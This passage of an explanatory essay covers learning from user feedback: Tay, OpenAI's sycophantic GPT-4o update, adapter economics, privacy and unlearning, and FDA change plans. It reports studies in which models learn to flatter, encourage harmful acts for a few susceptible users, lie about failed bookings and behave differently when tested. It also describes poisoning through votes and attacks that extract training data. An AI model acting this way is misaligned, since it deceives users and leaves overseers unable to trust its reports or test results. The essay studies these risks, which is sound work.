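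Researchers chose the training method, the tasks and the judge in all these experiments. The self-judging agents came closest to directing their own learning, because they decided which of their attempts to learn from. Dupoux and colleagues think current AI lacks three abilities, two of which are selecting its own training data and sensing its own performance. Letting the agents judge and select their own attempts made their performance decline, at least in a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

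There is a little evidence that this kind of learning can speed up later improvement. In Dong and colleagues' games, a better model produced better transcripts, which gave it better lessons for the next round. The researchers showed this over only a few rounds, using a human-designed procedure for extracting the lessons. In Kongsilp's shop, this feedback loop also ran in reverse, as agents that bought less had fewer successes to learn from the next day.

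## Tay and GPT-4o: when user feedback made a model worse

Kongsilp's agents learned bad lessons from simulated customers, but two well-known failures involved real users. In March 2016, Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch because it was posting racist messages. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. The common account, that both AIs learned the wrong thing from their users, is partly right for GPT-4o, but there is little evidence for it in Tay's case.

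### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Its pitch, quoted by Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." According to MIT Technology Review, Tay gained over 50,000 followers and sent more than 96,000 tweets. Some tweets praised Hitler, and one blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Microsoft deleted many of the worst and took Tay offline after about 16 hours.

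Microsoft first said of Tay that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In a later statement, printed in Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, the company blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could mean either that users tricked Tay or that it learned from them. On 25 March, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the tweets, and the company again blamed a coordinated attack, according to the BBC's *Tay*.

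### Did Tay learn from its users?

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user wrote next. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that users had dictated many of the nastiest ones this way. The AI Incident Database reproduces The Verge's report.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, reconstructed the timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan started provoking Tay at about 11 in the morning, and he found no sign that this changed Tay over the next few hours. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on the "repeat after me" command, and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan. Thomas first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated phrases and was reusing them in other conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day, after searching for examples and finding none.

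The blogger Davi Ottenheimer went further in *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016). He claimed to have analysed tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and found that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. But he was arguing hard for one side, and he describes the sample he posted as small and non-random.

Tay also gave some odd replies that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought the sentence looked assembled from a large body of text. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft had built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, so Tay could have learned the association before anyone on Twitter spoke to it.

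It is also unclear where the command came from. Thomas inferred in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) that it was a hand-written rule left over from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot. The match is poor, because the version of ALICE he tried obeyed "repeat this" but answered "repeat after me" with three dots. Thomas had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft has not confirmed his theory.

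Tay may still have learned something. Walker (2016) quotes one of its developers, who said that talking to Tay made it smarter "in terms of how she can speak to you". That could mean keeping notes on each user, storing phrases to reuse with everybody, or training on the day's tweets. Only training would have changed a model's weights. Tay's logs might settle this by showing whether people who never used the command got more offensive replies as the day went on.

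The usual retelling leaves out this uncertainty. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning (Hack Liberty hosts a copy), states that Tay used its conversations as training data, and cites only Microsoft's apology. A later version on PromptRiskDB adds that Tay internalised the language and repeated it unprompted to innocent users. A memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), still lists Tay among prominent real-world cases of data poisoning. But NIST, the American standards agency, defines poisoning as introducing corrupted data during training, so a chatbot that repeats a slur on request hasn't been poisoned in this sense.

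Tay is good evidence that strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot within hours of its release, but much weaker evidence that they can corrupt it by teaching it.

### How approval became flattery

OpenAI's failure is better documented. The company published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. The programmer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

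The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and praised them too readily. OpenAI reported that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour came from training before release, not from learning during a conversation. OpenAI had also trained its other major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 before releasing them.

The last stage of this training was reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

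An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen even if neither signal is badly wrong. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

| Reward | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Combined, with thumbs counting for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Combined, with thumbs counting for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

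Once the thumbs signal counts for more than a third, training favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still scores the frank one higher by as much as before.

We don't know how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that the combination may have contributed to the flattery. In its first account, OpenAI said more generally that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

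### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

The A/B test, on a small number of users, also looked good. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and by which of two answers users prefer. If votes had taught the model to flatter, the flattery was likely to count as an improvement in a test that used votes. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias.

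Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against good results from two kinds of test and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

### The rollback and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday, the company started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and some or all of them were using the faulty version for up to five days.

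OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to human testers' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update first. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. These changes address the fault OpenAI had found, but most also lengthen the time between a user's reaction and a released model.

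### Manipulation aimed at a few users

ChatGPT got worse because ordinary users rewarded responses that pleased them and training reinforced those responses, without anyone attacking the system. Half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the same danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* and found more alarming results.

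Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that already had safety training, over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users and gave sensible advice to almost everyone else.

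Feedback from a small share of users can be enough to make a model worse, because the model doesn't have to treat everybody alike. Suppose 98 users out of 100 give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. Honest advice for everybody earns an average of 0.96, while encouragement for everybody earns −0.96. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can earn 1.00 by giving each group the answer it rewards, and an operator watching the average would see a slight improvement.

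In another setting, the chatbot's tool for booking tickets failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to downvote the chatbot when it admitted one, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In 2026, Kongsilp's airline agent similarly went wrong because it learned from customers who thanked it for work it hadn't done.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible. Williams and colleagues also let some models write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always used it to justify the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it wouldn't reliably have exposed the problem.

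Language models played all the users in these experiments, and the descriptions of the susceptible ones implied they were gullible. The researchers report that the targeting also appeared without such obvious cues, and that harmful behaviour increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. All these models are now old. The GPT-4o update later supported the milder part of the finding, since approval from real users probably did push that widely used model towards flattery. But OpenAI described a general change in tone and reported no manipulation aimed at vulnerable people, so the evidence for the more worrying part, targeted manipulation, still comes only from simulations.

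### When the bad feedback is deliberate

Hostile users are a different problem because they choose their feedback to change what the model tells other people. People often argue that millions of honest votes will outweigh a few malicious ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with no special access, who could only write prompts and vote on answers, could plant false information in a model that later trains on those votes.

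With a few hundred interactions, the attack could make a 7-billion-parameter model assert invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code, even for users who had no part in the attack. General ability hardly changed, so a routine test of it would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers put the bad examples straight into the training data for comparison, the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

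These results don't show that one person could do this to ChatGPT. The bad examples made up 10% of a training set of only 2,000 examples, and no single user supplies close to a tenth of a large product's feedback. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. If this also holds for votes, having more honest users would protect a model less than one might expect.

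Whether the damage lasts depends on what the model trains on next. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the effect of poisoned preferences on a model for images and text persisted through five passes of training. But every pass included the poisoned examples, so we can't tell whether clean data would have removed the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from biased public comments planted in the text for a model's first stage of training. Later training on instructions left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. These models are all tiny by current standards. A product that keeps learning from the same users may also keep taking in the same poisoned feedback.

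### What filtering, delay and rollback cost

These failures may not be a reason to avoid learning from users, because a developer can filter out bad feedback, wait before releasing what the model has learned, and restore an earlier version if something still goes wrong. The two incidents partly support this, since Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within a week. But each safeguard slows the process, and speed is part of what makes learning from users attractive.

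Williams and colleagues had a second language model reject conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In most of their settings, it rejected a large fraction of all conversations. If a filter discards 60% of conversations, collecting a batch of the same size takes two and a half times as long. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't reliably stop it. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter missed this because each such remark looks harmless. Adding ordinary safety data was less effective. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on the safety benchmarks.

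Filters have a different weakness against hostile users, who can stay within the rules and give feedback that looks normal. A developer could limit how much any one account contributes. This would slow learning very little and help against a lone attacker, but it would help much less against a coordinated group like the one that targeted Tay. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) looks for mathematical guarantees that hold even if the attacker adapts as the system learns. Its test on human feedback used a simple scoring model, so the result is far from a guarantee for a whole chatbot.

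Waiting to see an update's effects slows training. OpenAI needed about two days of full use to see that its update was bad. If Cursor watched each new version of Composer for two days before starting the next five-hour cycle, each cycle would take 53 hours, more than ten times as long. Cursor could keep training during the wait, but it would then be using reactions to an outdated version, which its short cycle is meant to avoid. Some harms also take much longer to appear. If a developer wants to reward answers that users still value after a month, it has to wait a month for the reward or train a model to predict it, and that prediction can be wrong too.

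Rolling back a model discards whatever it learned since the last good version. When OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, it lost any real improvements along with the flattery. If Cursor noticed a fault two days after it appeared, it would have to discard nine or ten updates. Training could then bring the fault back unless Cursor also found the bad data or fixed the reward. It may also be hard to choose which version to restore. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested models at intervals while training them on false statements, and found that their answers often stayed the same for a long time and then switched abruptly. The last version that passes a test may therefore already have been trained on most of the bad data. A rollback also can't undo advice that someone has already followed.

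I think the reply is right about products that learn slowly. A company that releases a few updates a year has time to use all three safeguards, and GPT-4o's flattery got through mainly because OpenAI relied on measures with the same fault. The reply is much less convincing for a system meant to learn within hours, because nobody can observe two days of consequences in five hours. Limits on accounts and searches for suspicious patterns can help against attackers, but not against millions of sincere votes for flattery. To deal with those votes, the developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased.

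### The four questions

An ordinary training run changed GPT-4o before release, and the model's weights stayed fixed while people used it. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know whether or when Tay changed.

GPT-4o's flattery lasted less than a week but could reach every user of the model. Tay's tweets were public, so even a reply to one person could reach thousands. Microsoft took Tay offline so soon that no one knows how long anything it learned would have lasted.

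Neither Tay nor GPT-4o chose what it learned. OpenAI chose and weighted GPT-4o's reward signals and overruled its testers' doubts. Users supplied votes, but probably few of them meant to make ChatGPT flatter people. Some of Tay's users did mean to make it worse, though they controlled only what they typed.

There is no sign that either system's learning sped up later improvement. OpenAI's staff improved the release process after the GPT-4o failure, which probably made it slower. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, however, each round of training did build on the last. The trained model drew more approval from its users, and the next round trained it on that approval. Its reward score kept rising while its harmful behaviour grew more extreme.

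## Giving each customer a separately updated model: cost and privacy

GPT-4o's flattery could reach hundreds of millions of people because they all used the same weights. If each person or company had a model that learned only from them, anything bad it learned would affect only that customer, and it could adapt to a workplace unlike any other. Separate models could also be very expensive, since AI services are cheap largely because many customers share one set of weights at once. The cost depends mostly on how many weights must differ between customers.

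### Why sharing weights makes inference cheap

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read weights from memory, which is slow, and then do arithmetic with them. Once a chip has read a weight, it can use it for many requests, so providers group requests into a batch and produce the next token for all of them in one step. In *Reiner Pope*, a lecture on Patel's podcast, Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, compares these steps to trains that leave about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. Running a step for one request costs nearly as much as running it for a full batch.

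Adding requests lowers the cost per token until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. To find that point, let B be the number of requests in the batch, b the bytes per weight, W the bytes that the chips can read per second and F the operations they can do per second. N_total is the number of weights in the model, and N_active is the number that any one token uses. Each step then involves:

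reading time = bN_total / W

arithmetic time = 2BN_active / F

The 2 is there because each active weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. Setting the two times equal gives the break-even batch size:

B = (b/2)(F/W)(N_total/N_active)

A smaller batch leaves the arithmetic units idle for part of each step. Once the batch is large enough to keep them busy, arithmetic limits the speed, and adding more requests no longer lowers the cost per token because each request needs its own arithmetic.

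### DeepSeek V3 on an H100

DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a mixture-of-experts design. In most of its layers, each token passes through only 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token. At the low precision DeepSeek uses, each parameter takes up about one byte.

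NVIDIA lists its H100 chip as reading 3.35 trillion bytes per second and doing 3,958 trillion operations per second at this precision. A footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet says that the second figure assumes sparsity, a pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip work, and that the speed is half as high without it. So F is 1,979 trillion, and

B = ½ × (1,979 / 3.35) × (671 / 37) ≈ 5,400

One copy of the model needs at least nine H100s, because each has 80 gigabytes of memory. This doesn't change the result, since nine chips together read and compute nine times as fast as one.

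In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel puts the break-even batch size for the same model at over 2,400. His flashcards for the lecture, also titled *Reiner Pope*, calculate this as 300 × 8. The 300 is close to the 295 that (b/2)(F/W) gives here. The 8 is the ratio of total to active experts if 32 of the 256 are active, but DeepSeek's report says only 8 are. Correcting only that ratio would raise the batch size to 9,600, but attention and some other parts of the model work on every token, so the ratio of total to active parameters for the whole model is about 18. Patel's figure is therefore too low by more than half, which strengthens his point. Pope adds that operators usually run batches two or three times the break-even size, because real chips fall short of their listed speeds.

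DeepSeek's own service offers a rough check. Every weight in a single expert is active for the tokens that reach it, so an expert breaks even at about 295 tokens. DeepSeek reports that each expert usually handles no more than 256 when generating text, and that memory access is the bottleneck, as the formula predicts. (DeepSeek used the H800, a close relative of the H100.)

### What a private copy would cost

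Patel estimates that giving one person a fully separate model might make computing 100 or more times less efficient. He doesn't show his working, but the same calculation supports his estimate. For a single request, the chips need to read only the 37 billion active weights, which takes about 11 milliseconds of one H100's time, while the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.037 milliseconds. Each token therefore takes about 295 times as much chip time as it would in a break-even batch.

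The penalty falls slowly at first, because ten requests use different experts and the chips have to read more of the model. If each token picks its experts at random, the formula gives these figures:

| Requests running at once | Chip time per token, compared with a break-even batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 295 |
| 10 | 155 |
| 100 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 |
| 5,400 | 1 |

Measured differences are smaller. In *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025), the throughput of a mixture-of-experts model rose about twentyfold as the number of simultaneous requests went from 2 to 768. Large batches have overheads that the formula leaves out, so 295 is probably too high for a real system.

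However, the table counts only the time when the chips are working. A private copy also takes up memory when the customer isn't using it, unless the provider unloads it and makes the customer wait for it to reload. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for H800s in 2024, renting nine chips for a year costs about $158,000. DeepSeek generates text on units of 144 chips, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a layout that only makes sense with a great many users.

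Patel concludes that personalised weights strongly favour big organisations, whose employees and agents could fill a batch by themselves. Such organisations would have to be very big. A company with 54,000 employees would have 5,400 requests at once if each employee had an agent that was writing 10% of the time, and the batch would shrink in the evening. Pope calculates that even a batch of 2,000 amounts to about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide Gemini traffic he remembers Google announcing.

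The formula also leaves out the context. To write each token, a model with ordinary attention reads stored keys and values for all the text so far. These differ for every request, so a batch can't share them. Longer contexts therefore raise the break-even batch size, and beyond some length no batch is large enough. They also narrow the gap between private and shared models, because both have to read these keys and values.

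Reading a prompt is another exception. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, so one request can keep a chip busy. Separate weights would therefore add much less to the cost of an agent that reads a thousand pages and writes one than to that of a chatbot that writes long answers. Training on a customer's records also processes tokens in parallel. By the usual estimate, one training pass takes about three times the arithmetic of reading the same text, so updating a private model may cost less than running it.

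### Sharing the model and separating the adapters

Most of the extra cost disappears if customers share the base model and have only their own adapters. Suppose the taxi model charges 2 dollars a kilometre, one firm's adapter adds 0.30 and another's subtracts 0.10. The server can multiply every distance by 2 in one batch, then add each firm's correction. For a language model, the output of one layer is

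y = xW₀ + xAC

where x is the input, W₀ is the shared grid of weights, and A and C are the customer's two much smaller grids. The server computes xW₀ for everybody together and xAC separately for each customer. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 20 columns and C has 20 rows, they contain about 164,000 between them, or 1%. The number 20 is the adapter's rank.

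Vladimir Nesov, who comments on AI progress online, expects this difference in cost to determine what companies sell first. He thinks the first products marketed as continual learning will update perhaps a hundredth of the parameters, or fewer, because batching then works much as it does now. He says a provider could keep updating the full model for a single problem if one user had a swarm of agents working on it, because the swarm could fill a batch by itself, but he considers this too niche to come first.

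Recent measurements broadly support him on cost. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, timed batches of 256 requests on two small models. When the number of different adapters per batch rose from 8 to 128, the time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.7 to 80.0 on Mistral-7B. With sixteen times as many adapters, each token therefore took a little over twice as long. With fully separate models, the operator would have needed 128 copies, each handling about two requests.

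Some of this slowdown is avoidable. The standard software set aside a full batch's worth of work for every adapter, and sizing that work to the actual number of requests cut the time spent on adapters by about 28%. Combining this change with switching off a request's adapter partway through the answer raised throughput by up to three times, but reduced accuracy by an average of 2.9% in relative terms.

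One graphics card can serve more customers when their adapters are very small. *Scute* (2026) served 1,024 customers from one RTX A6000, a workstation card, using adapters of only a few megabytes each. Real traffic tends to concentrate on a few popular adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) used this pattern to decide which chips should hold which adapters, and needed up to 50% fewer chips for the same response times.

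Adapters for mixture-of-experts models take more memory, because each expert normally gets its own piece of the adapter. Chen and colleagues calculate that an adapter of rank 64 takes 0.21 gigabytes for Llama3 8B, or about 1.3% of the model's size. For Qwen3 30B, which has 128 experts per layer, it takes 6.18 gigabytes, or about 10%. A hundred gigabytes of memory would hold 474 adapters for the first model but only 16 for the second. Chen and colleagues keep the adapters on separate servers that exchange intermediate results with the main model, which let the system handle about three times as many requests on average within strict limits on delay. Without separate servers, keeping a Qwen3 30B adapter to Nesov's figure of a hundredth of the model's size would mean a rank of about 6.

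### What an adapter may fail to learn

A low rank limits what an adapter can change. At rank 1, an adapter can respond to one pattern in a layer's input with one kind of change to the layer's output. If a hospital needs two unrelated changes in response to two unrelated cues, the adapter needs at least rank 2 in that layer. A model has many layers and common ranks are 32 to 128, so an adapter can probably store a few dozen preferences, but it might not be able to store what someone learns over years in a profession.

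There is little direct evidence on that. As Kongsilp noted, adapters tend to learn less than full training. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Llama 3 models trained through adapters did well on their tasks but reproduced almost none of their training text. That is good for privacy but bad for a firm that wants its model to memorize 10,000 part numbers. The firm could keep the part numbers in notes and use the adapter for habits that are hard to write down.

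Nesov thinks methods that change every weight would probably be almost as capable if they used adapters instead. Patel's economic argument holds only if adapters are clearly less capable, at least for the knowledge companies care about, and he states this as a condition. If Nesov is right, hardly anyone needs the product that carries the penalty of 100 times or more.

### Lock-in

Adapters would still leave customers dependent on their provider. Patel notes that a programmer can now start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code, because neither has learned anything the other lacks. Once a model has improved through months of work with a company, switching would be like firing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the provider could charge much more. He expects companies to resist and providers to respond by subsidising customers who allow training on their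 sessions or by withholding the best models from those who don't.

The comparison with an employee seems too strong to me. An employee takes her experience with her, whereas a company that switches providers can keep the records its model learned from. It could use them to train a new adapter for a rival's model, perhaps overnight, though it couldn't move the old adapter, because the grids fit only the model they were trained with. The old provider would also have to train a new adapter whenever it replaced its own base model. The strength of the lock-in therefore depends on whether the contract lets the customer export its sessions, including the corrections, and use them to train a competitor's model.

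### What a model can reveal about its training data

As long as the server applies the right adapter, one customer can't query a model that has learned from another. But if a company's adapter learns from the personnel department's sessions, an intern there might be able to extract a colleague's salary from it. Software can check who is asking before it retrieves a note, but an adapter has no such check, so the company would need separate adapters for groups with different access.

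Others can extract private data from a model trained on it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tested an attack on a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned with an adapter. With a rank-8 adapter, the attack recovered 17 distinct pieces of personal information when it took only the model's most likely output, and 165 when it sampled many outputs. With a rank-64 adapter, which has eight times as many trainable weights, it recovered 23 and 199. This fits *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), in which memorisation rose with rank and then levelled off.

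An attacker may also learn whether a given record was in the training data, even without recovering any text. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites research on adapters in which an attack could often do this. The attack scored about 0.77, meaning that it would correctly rank a record from the training data against one from elsewhere 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the adapter belongs to a cancer clinic, revealing that a woman's record was in the data breaches her privacy.

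### Why deleting a lesson is hard

Training spreads what a model learns across many weights, so a provider can't delete a piece of information from them as it would delete a note. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, which is far too expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed unlearning methods, which instead adjust the trained weights to remove particular information.

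Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of these methods in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained a model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then made it unlearn some of them. One method pushed the correct characters down to very low probabilities, so the model usually produced nonsense when asked for a postcode. The researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each position.

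This attack requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't normally have. The 97% figure was also the most striking result in a test on invented data. The attack would still matter to a regulator who has to verify a deletion, or if someone stole the weights. Weaker attacks don't need this access. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews several studies in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language recovered information that a model had supposedly forgotten.

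Separate adapters make deletion much easier. If a customer leaves, the provider can erase her adapter and leave the base model alone, because it never contained her data. If she wants to remove a single lesson from March, the provider can go back to the adapter saved before that lesson and retrain it on everything since except the lesson. The provider would also have to search later sessions for the same information, because the model may have repeated it in an April transcript that was used for training in May.

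### Pooling lessons across customers

Separate adapters may also require many customers to teach the same lesson. Patel expects providers to merge what the separate copies learn into the main model. He admits that this may be technically harder than updating one customer's weights and proposes no method, but he predicts that "in due time that too will be solved."

Averaging adapters number by number can fail even when customers agree. In the taxi model, an adapter's correction is the product of two numbers, A and C. If one firm has A = 1 and C = 1, and another has A = −1 and C = −1, both have learned to add 1 dollar per kilometre. The average of each number is 0, so the merged adapter adds nothing. Averaging the products avoids this, but the merged adapter generally needs a higher rank to store the result. It also doesn't help when customers disagree. If one firm wants 3 dollars per kilometre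 and another wants 1, an average of 2 suits neither.

A provider could instead collect everyone's sessions and train one shared model on them, much as Cursor does with Composer. That avoids merging adapters, but private facts could reach any customer who asks the right question, and a malicious customer could train false lessons into the model everyone uses. Deleting one company's data would mean retraining the shared model or making it unlearn that data. The provider would also need permission under each customer's data terms.

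One compromise is to pool only what many customers have taught independently, such as a change in a popular software library, and leave everything else in the adapters. Another is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the weights and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. Both work best for common lessons, because they are meant to keep other customers from learning what only one company could teach, such as how its unusual factory works, even though such lessons are often the most valuable to others.

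### The four questions

An adapter changes between answers, when a training job updates it, and stays fixed while the model writes.

An update to a customer's adapter can last as long as the provider keeps the same base model. When the base model changes, the provider has to train a new adapter. The update affects only that customer, which may be one person or a company of 50,000. Pooling updates across customers would extend it to all of them, along with any secrets or mistakes it contained.

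The provider chooses the rank, the training method and the measure of success. A company with its own adapter could have more say than an ordinary ChatGPT user, since it could decide which departments' sessions to train on and have its own staff test each update.

None of the experiments on serving adapters measured whether updating a separate adapter for each customer speeds up later improvement, because the adapters didn't change. Keeping the adapters separate probably weakens any such effect, since what one customer's adapter learns can't help another's. A better adapter may help a company's employees produce better work for it to learn from, but its rank and training method stay as the provider set them.

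## Testing and approving a model that keeps changing

If a provider retrains 1,000 customers' adapters overnight, by morning it has 1,000 untested models. A safety test applies only to the version tested, and official approval usually relies on such tests. Regulators in the United States and the European Union can still approve products that keep learning by settling the permitted changes in advance. But they wrote these rules for medical devices and other high-risk systems, and the rules fit general chatbots badly.

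### Why test results expire

When a government institute tests a model before release, its report stays accurate only while users get that same model. In its essay on CodeBot, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines three ways in which six months of learning from users could make such a report out of date:

- Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when tested.
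- Users argue with its refusals, and most of them turn out to have a legitimate purpose. CodeBot learns that arguing is a sign of legitimacy and refuses less often.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users.

The second change can happen without an attacker, and more honest users wouldn't prevent it. Suppose 100 users argue with CodeBot's refusal to write an exploit. Ninety-five are professionals testing their own systems and five are criminals. All 100 are pleased if CodeBot gives in and annoyed if it keeps refusing. Every vote favours giving in, because the criminals' future victims aren't in the conversation.

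Safety training currently comes late, so little can overwrite it before release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an online essay, calls this a "last-mover advantage" and argues that continual learning removes it. An update can damage skills the model isn't practising, as happened to Kongsilp's agent with telecom tasks. It could damage refusals as well, because they depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour.

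### What researchers have measured

CodeBot is imaginary, and the essay reports no measurements. The closest evidence on refusals comes from simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned from users' votes to encourage harmful acts, often without doing worse on standard safety tests. The models had learned to treat certain users differently, and the tests didn't reproduce those users' situations. In the third scenario, CodeBot instead learns to recognise a test, but the evaluator gets a misleading result in both cases.

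In those simulations, some users directly rewarded harmful answers. The effects of ordinary further training are less clear. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, collects related findings, mostly from models that were trained once and then left unchanged. Training on one specific kind of bad behaviour made models misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a more harmless case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. Abilities can spread too. Adding computer code to a model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. Safeguards can also weaken during a single long conversation, even though the weights stay fixed.

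These findings make the CodeBot scenarios plausible, but they don't show how quickly refusals would erode in a product that learns from everyday use. An evaluator would need to know that speed to tell how long a test result stays valid. Suppose a model gets five updates a day and each lowers its refusal rate by 0.02 percentage points. After a month, its refusal rate has dropped by 3 points, and the old test result is seriously misleading. If each update lowers it by only 0.001 points, the drop is 0.15 points, and the result is still a fair description.

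### The FDA's approval of future updates

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve updates in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes described in it without applying again each time. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for devices meant to evolve over time.

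The current version of the guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the planned changes;
2. the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

A company might make software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and plan to retrain it every three months so that it works with more types of scanner. The plan might require each new version to detect at least 92% of the strokes in 500 scans that it never trained on. The impact assessment might address whether training on scans from new scanners could make the software worse with old ones, and how the company would notice. The plan doesn't cover a later change that makes the software look for tumours as well. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission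 and includes a flowchart for deciding, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

With such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure for producing new versions and may never review the version that a hospital is using. The procedure therefore has to remain reliable when used repeatedly. If a new version of the stroke software really detects only 91% of strokes, it has about a 24% chance of reaching 92% on 500 scans by luck. If the maker trains four such versions and tests each on a fresh set of 500, the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require a second test of any version that passes.

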